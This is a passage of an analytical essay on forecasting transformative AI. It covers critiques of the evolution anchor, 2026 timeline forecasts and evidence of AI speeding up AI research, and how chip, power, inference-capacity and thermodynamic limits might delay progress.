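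Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other criticisms and tried to quantify them. They calculate that running one copy of Minecraft for the whole of evolution would add only 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a standard simulation of the atmosphere 4 × 10^29, both negligible beside 10^41. But one copy of Minecraft could not hold 10^21 worms. If each worm's surroundings needed as much computation as Minecraft uses for one player, they would take 50 million times as much as the worm's nervous system, and the total would be 5 × 10^48 FLOP. Sempere's objection could therefore be far more serious than their figures suggest, unless a few simple worlds shared by many animals would be enough.

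Ahuja and Schmidt also report much higher totals. A blogger called Meandering Moose reached 10^60 by assuming that a simulation must include every atom in living things and their environment, at one FLOP per atom per second. Ege Erdil reached 10^45 by dividing the energy in sunlight by Landauer's limit, then reducing the result to account for the inefficiency of real organisms and the energy that never reaches them.

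Ahuja and Schmidt refined Erdil's method by assuming that nature turns energy into computation no more efficiently than a human body does. Their upper bound was 2 × 10^40 FLOP, slightly below Cotra's figure, but the method as they describe it gives a much larger number. A body that uses 100 watts to support a brain of 10^15 FLOP/s performs 10^13 FLOP per joule, and the Earth has absorbed about 4 × 10^33 joules of sunlight in the past billion years. Multiplying the two gives 4 × 10^46 FLOP. Their lower figure must therefore depend on further reductions, such as assuming that only a tiny share of the sunlight goes into computation.

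The true figure might also be higher because evolution on Earth may have been lucky. People can only find themselves on a planet where evolution produced intelligence, even if it fails on almost all others, so a computer that reran evolution might have to try many times. Erdil estimated that this could raise the requirement up to a millionfold. He also gave a reason to make no correction, which is that the abilities behind general intelligence seem to have appeared within the last 10 million years. If evolution had depended on several very unlikely steps, they would probably be spread more evenly over the history of life.

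The best reason to think the figure too high is that evolution was not directed at producing intelligence. Cotra observes that the number of worms depended on the food supply, not on how many were useful for developing better brains. Survival also depended heavily on chance, so natural selection acted on a noisy signal. A computer training a neural network calculates how each parameter contributed to an error and adjusts them all at once. Selection gets much less information from an animal's whole life, essentially the number of offspring it leaves.

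Recent models are strong evidence for this view. By Cotra's numbers, the 10^26 FLOP of a frontier training run equal ten seconds of evolution. Yet the resulting models can write computer programs and translate sentences, abilities that took evolution hundreds of millions of years to produce after the first nerve cells appeared. Either training is far more efficient than evolution at producing such abilities, or the activity of nerve cells is a poor measure of what evolution did. Ahuja and Schmidt lean towards the second explanation and call the conversion of evolution into FLOP "weird".

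The evolution anchor is best read as a generous estimate of the computation needed. Cotra estimated a 90% chance that 10^41 FLOP or less would be enough with the methods of 2020, and she gave the anchor only a 10% weight in her forecast. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the evaluation group Apollo Research, would have lowered the weight to 3%. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, rejected all the anchors because he expected AI to advance through new methods that no biological comparison could predict.

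The dispute over the anchor mattered less to Cotra's forecast than her assumption about software progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds that removing the extreme anchors would hardly change the forecast, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out. Her largest error was underestimating how quickly better methods would make training more efficient. She expected efficiency to grow about 1.3 times each year, but it grew about threefold. Over six years, that difference compounds to a factor of 150.

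## What the limits imply for when transformative AI arrives and how fast it develops

Cotra's 2020 forecast started from estimates of the computation done by brains and evolution. Forecasters in 2026 mostly start from how fast existing models are improving and how much those models speed up the research that leads to the next ones. Several now expect AI to overtake the best human researchers within a year or two, which would leave little time for any physical limit to slow progress first.

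### Current forecasts

The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, has published one of the detailed forecasts with the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They mean, roughly, AI good enough that a company would do better with AI researchers alone than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks will arrive before 2028. Such AI would probably be transformative, though its effects on the world would come later than the model itself.

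Lifland and colleagues used several methods, which gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it seems, because much of the data describes a single company, Anthropic. Their biggest piece of evidence was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

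The group's forecasts have changed a lot in a year. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that rate, the period in which AI goes from writing all code to superintelligence would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. They expected slower growth in training computation and research staff to delay it further. As late as August, the most aggressive version of their model gave less than a 4% chance of the speed-up they now infer from METR's report, and a forecast that one report can change this much could also change back.

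Others have also moved their forecasts earlier. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks very rapid progress is close. Most economists, by contrast, forecast modest growth, which amounts to predicting that transformative AI will come much later or not at all.

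### Which limits fall near those dates

| Limit | If recent trends continue | On slower assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs more EUV machines than exist | 2029 | 2031, if AI needs half as many |
| AI needs more new electricity each year than the IEA expects the world to add | 2028–29 | about 2033, if AI's power doubles every two years |
| AI's heat reaches one watt per square metre | about 2040 | 2054, if AI's power doubles every two years |
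| Chips reach the CMOS efficiency limit | mid-2040s | late 2080s, if only the manufacturing process improves |
| Chips reach Landauer's limit | mid-2070s | after 2100, if efficiency improves 14% a year |

If the AI Futures Project is right about 2027, only the existing shortages of memory and wafers could matter in time, and they could not matter much. Suppose they had cut the growth of the world's stock of chips from 2.5-fold a year to 1.6-fold from the end of September 2026. By the end of 2027:

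- 2.5^1.25 = 3.1 times the stock of September 2026 on trend
- 1.6^1.25 = 1.8 times with the shortage
- ln(3.1 / 1.8) / ln 2.5 = 0.6 years

World AI computation would be about seven months behind its old trend. For a forecast that transformative AI arrives in 2030, shortages of chips and power are serious obstacles, because they begin a year or so earlier. For any later date, they may be the most important consideration. Planetary heat and Landauer's limit are irrelevant in any of these cases.

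The leading developers would feel a world shortage later than other users, because they can outbid those users. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that Anthropic's spending on computing grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI capacity at the end of 2025. If they held half, and their capacity grew fourfold a year while the world's grew 2.5-fold, their share would rise 1.6-fold a year. They could keep that up for about 18 months before they held all of the world's AI capacity.

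### How slower growth in computation would delay AI

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give the clearest model of such a delay in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measure progress by an AI's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the software tasks that the AI completes with a 50% success rate. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

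Computation enters their model twice. A model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, so training it with more FLOP helps directly. Better software also raises effective compute, and Whitfill and colleagues assume that researchers find it by running experiments, which need chips as well. Ideas get harder to find, so keeping software improving at a steady rate requires steady growth in experiments:

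growth of software = (λ / β) × growth of computation for experiments,

where λ measures how much extra experiments speed up discovery and β how quickly ideas get harder. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of a developer's computation, the two effects combine into a simple rule:

future progress = past progress × (future growth of computation / past growth of computation).

Growth here means the logarithm of the yearly factor. Whitfill and colleagues applied the rule to OpenAI's spending plans, in which growth slows from about 2028. They project that AI able to do month-long tasks with 50% reliability would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029, and with 80% reliability seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after growth slows.

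The same rule shows what would happen in a severe slowdown, with growth falling from 2.5-fold to 1.3-fold a year at the end of 2030. The lower rate is roughly what better chips alone would provide if AI's power supply stopped growing.

- ln 1.3 / ln 2.5 = 0.262 / 0.916 = 0.29
- 1 / 0.29 = about 3.5 years to make one year's worth of progress at the old pace

With a milder slowdown to 1.6-fold growth a year, the rate at which chip sales might grow once AI uses nearly all the EUV machines, what would have taken one year would take just under two.

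| Milestone's date if growth stays at 2.5-fold | If growth falls to 1.6-fold after 2030 | If growth falls to 1.3-fold after 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | end of 2027 | end of 2027 |
| End of 2030 | end of 2030 | end of 2030 |
| End of 2032 | late 2034 | end of 2037 |
| End of 2035 | autumn 2040 | mid-2048 |
| End of 2040 | mid-2050 | late 2065 |

A slowdown in computing growth after 2030 doesn't change a forecast that transformative AI will arrive in 2027, but it delays a forecast of 2035 by more than 12 years. The slowdown therefore widens disagreement about timelines.

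The last column is somewhat too pessimistic, because software progress would not slow immediately. Researchers would still have recent, relatively easy ideas to work through. If software and hardware have contributed equally to progress, and doubling the number of experiments doubles the rate of discovery, the delayed dates in that column move two to two and a half years earlier.

Whitfill and colleagues tested part of the model on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Within each family, developers had used the same methods and varied the computation. On a logarithmic scale, the time horizon rose roughly in a straight line with training computation, though the line flattened somewhat at the top. A single slope shared by both families accounted for about 91% of the variation within each. These results reasonably support the claim that more training computation lengthens the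 time horizon predictably. They provide no evidence for the other half of the model, the assumption that software progress depends on experiments and not on the number of researchers. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts hold only if AI cannot accelerate software research by supplying the labour.

The AI Futures Project's model also ties milestones to effective compute. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe how they set the amount needed for an AI that can replace a company's programmers. They first based it on time horizons, and more recently on how much AI already speeds up coding. But their model includes AI's contribution to research, so progress in the model can accelerate even while growth in chips slows.

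### Whether software can keep improving without more chips

AI progress might keep accelerating even if the world's stock of chips stopped growing. An AI able to do research could look for better software, which would let the same chips run more and smarter AI researchers. Those researchers would then find further improvements. Forethought's uncertain estimate is that software could improve by 12 orders of magnitude, which would leave a lot of room for this feedback loop to continue.

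The objection is that researchers need chips to test their ideas. If a million AI researchers share the computers that a thousand people used before, most will spend their time waiting. One key question, according to Josephson in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, is whether improvements found on small models carry over to large ones. If they do, researchers can run thousands of small tests instead of a single big one. But if the most important advances show their value only at large scale, the supply of chips will limit how fast research advances.

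Economists have a formula for this kind of problem, and Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies it to AI research. With equal weights on the two inputs:

pace of software progress = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × computation^ρ)^(1/ρ).

The number ρ measures how easily one input can substitute for the other. As ρ approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and computation, and enough labour can produce any pace of progress. If ρ is negative, adding more of one input eventually stops helping unless the other also grows. Forethought's example uses a ρ of −0.2. With that value and fixed computation, progress levels off at around 30 times the current pace, however many researchers there are. The table also holds computation fixed and sets the current pace to 1.

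| Research labour | ρ close to 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 3.2 | 2.8 | 1.8 |
| 100 times | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| 1,000 times | 32 | 10 | 2 |
| Unlimited | no maximum | 32 | 2 |

The strength of this objection depends almost entirely on ρ, which nobody has measured well for AI research. At −1 the objection is decisive, since no amount of artificial labour can do more than double the pace. At −0.2 it is much weaker, because the limit is about thirty times the present pace. That would fit ten years of software progress into four months, at least until ideas became much harder to find. AI researchers might also replace some experiments in ways that past research gives little guide to, such as by designing each test more carefully or predicting its result without running it.

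### The evidence from Anthropic and Google DeepMind

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best evidence on this dispute so far. A small team spent 11 weeks studying internal data on models, computing and staff and interviewing about 15 employees, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain the doubled pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

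The size of the acceleration is uncertain. METR's estimates range from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and the figure falls to 1.4-fold when it includes other companies' models. Much of the evidence also concerns tasks with clear right answers.

If AI has doubled the pace, it must have sped up the researchers by far more than that. Cotra (2026) works backwards through the steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

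- Software is only one source of progress, so doubling the total requires software to improve about 2–3 times as fast.
- If labour and experiments matter equally, this takes (2 to 3)^2 = 4 to 9 times as much research labour.
- Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the figure may be about 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about 12 times. This closely matches Cotra's figure, but she calls hers very uncertain, and people often overestimate how much their tools help them.

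A two- to threefold gain in software progress from tenfold labour fits the first two columns of the table about equally well. It fits ρ = −1 less well, because the gain there could be only 1.8-fold. If the estimates are right, experiments are not yet the hard constraint that the strictest version of the objection requires. But we cannot infer from them what happens at a hundred or a thousand times the labour, where the columns diverge.

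Even this conclusion assumes that Anthropic's researchers did not also get extra chips for their experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that they probably did. A company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong incentive to buy more computation to test them. He uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computation^0.45. If both inputs rose tenfold, then:

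- 10^0.55 = 3.5-fold from labour
- 10^0.45 = 2.8-fold from computation
- 3.5 × 2.8 = 10-fold in total

After allowing for the additional computation, Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. This doesn't contradict METR's finding about training, because experiments use separate computation. If Tadepalli is right, a shortage of chips would slow research just when AI made researchers most productive. O'Shei (2026) similarly points out in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* that engineers who write tests in hours instead of days still have to wait for a cluster.

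METR found no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the information that would best settle how much experiments matter.

Google DeepMind's experience looks different from Anthropic's. In October 2026 it reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code. *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (The News International, 2026) reports an interview, published on 29 November, in which its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, described AI's help in designing, training and debugging its successors as a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. These statements could both be true.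 AI's help may only have offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, leaving the overall pace unchanged, or the speed-up may have come after the period covered by the October data. One interview is also weaker evidence than a measurement, and Anthropic may be ahead or unusual.

### The shortage of capacity for running models

Developers need chips to run trained models for customers. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates how much of this work the world's chips can do. It supposes that all 3.4 million of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, about 40% of world capacity at the end of 2025, were running Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open model with a trillion parameters.

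The number of tokens these chips could produce each second depends heavily on the length of the prompt, because longer prompts require more arithmetic and more data from memory for every new token. With a prompt of 8,000 tokens, the chips could produce 20 billion tokens a second. With 25,000, typical of a coding agent, they could produce 6 billion, and with 128,000 only 500 million.

Epoch AI estimates that capacity grows 3.4-fold a year and demand about tenfold, so the ratio of demand to supply nearly triples each year. It puts demand at present prices between 200 million and 4 billion tokens a second. At the higher figure and with short prompts, supply was still five times demand:

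- ln 5 / ln(10 / 3.4) = 1.5 years until demand catches up

With the longest prompts, the higher demand figure was already eight times what the chips could supply. Epoch AI estimates that Meta's employees averaged about a million tokens of output a day. At that rate, with 25,000-token prompts, the chips could serve about 520 million people. Apple allows some engineers up to $300 of AI use a day, enough for 25 million tokens from Kimi K2.6. At that rate, the same chips could serve only 21 million people, fewer than the world's roughly 30 million software engineers.

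The demand figures are much less reliable than the supply figures. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small, cheap models, and falling prices caused some of the growth. Better software also lets a smaller model do what a large one did a year earlier. Epoch AI therefore expects a shortage to raise the price of the largest models while ordinary users move to smaller ones. Anthropic has already lowered its usage limits during busy hours.

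Scarcity could delay transformative AI by its effects even if the capability arrived on time. Developers would give the best models first to whoever gained most from them, and one of the most profitable uses might be AI research itself. Progress would then continue while hospitals, schools and small firms waited. How long they waited would depend on how much computation each artificial worker needed. Even if EUV machines held sales below trend from 2029, the world would have bought about 1.5 billion H100-equivalents by the end of 2030:

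- at 10^15 FLOP/s each, Carlsmith's central figure for a brain, they could run up to 1.5 billion workers
- at 10^17 FLOP/s each, they could run only 15 million

The first number would be enough to transform most economies quickly. With the second, artificial workers would be scarce for years, and every extra chip factory and power station would speed up their spread.

### Whether thermodynamics rules out explosive growth

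Herrmann-Pillath, Nachtrieb and Smith all use thermodynamics to argue that AI-driven growth must run into limits. Their argument can be made stronger. Once chips approach Landauer's limit, more computation requires proportionally more energy, and the Earth can shed the extra heat only by getting warmer. Computation on Earth therefore has a ceiling that ordinary computers, which erase information, cannot exceed, however intelligent their designer. Explosive growth would reach that ceiling within decades, because a few dozen doublings produce an enormous increase. On this view, growth of 30% a year for a century is physically impossible.

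That much is correct, and people who forecast explosive growth should accept it, but it is an argument about how long such growth can last. At one watt of heat per square metre and with chips at the CMOS limit, the Earth could support about 7.5 million times the AI computation of September 2026. This leaves room for 23 doublings however fast they happen, which would take 17 years at the recent pace or less than two years if each took a month.

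A standard equation for growth towards a ceiling makes the point more exactly:

growth rate = r × (1 − C / K),

where r is the rate without any ceiling, C is the present level and K is the ceiling. With C at one part in 7.5 million of K, the ceiling slows growth by about a hundred-thousandth of one percent. At a tenth of the ceiling it slows growth by 10%, and at half by 50%. Nearly all the slowing comes in the last three or four doublings, by which time computation would have grown almost a millionfold. Real limits may be less polite than this equation, since land, water and local opposition can raise costs long before the planet as a whole gets too warm. Those are still reasons to examine particular obstacles, and the distant ceiling supplies none of them.

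Critics of explosive growth would have a stronger argument if they focused on how fast the energy supply can grow. Binder estimates that today's solar technology could double no faster than about every 13 months, because it takes so long to repay the energy used to build it. AI's power use is already doubling at roughly that rate. It can do so for now by taking electricity from the rest of the economy. Once AI uses most of the supply, its power use could grow faster than today only with equipment that repays its energy much sooner, such as Binder's untested plastic film.
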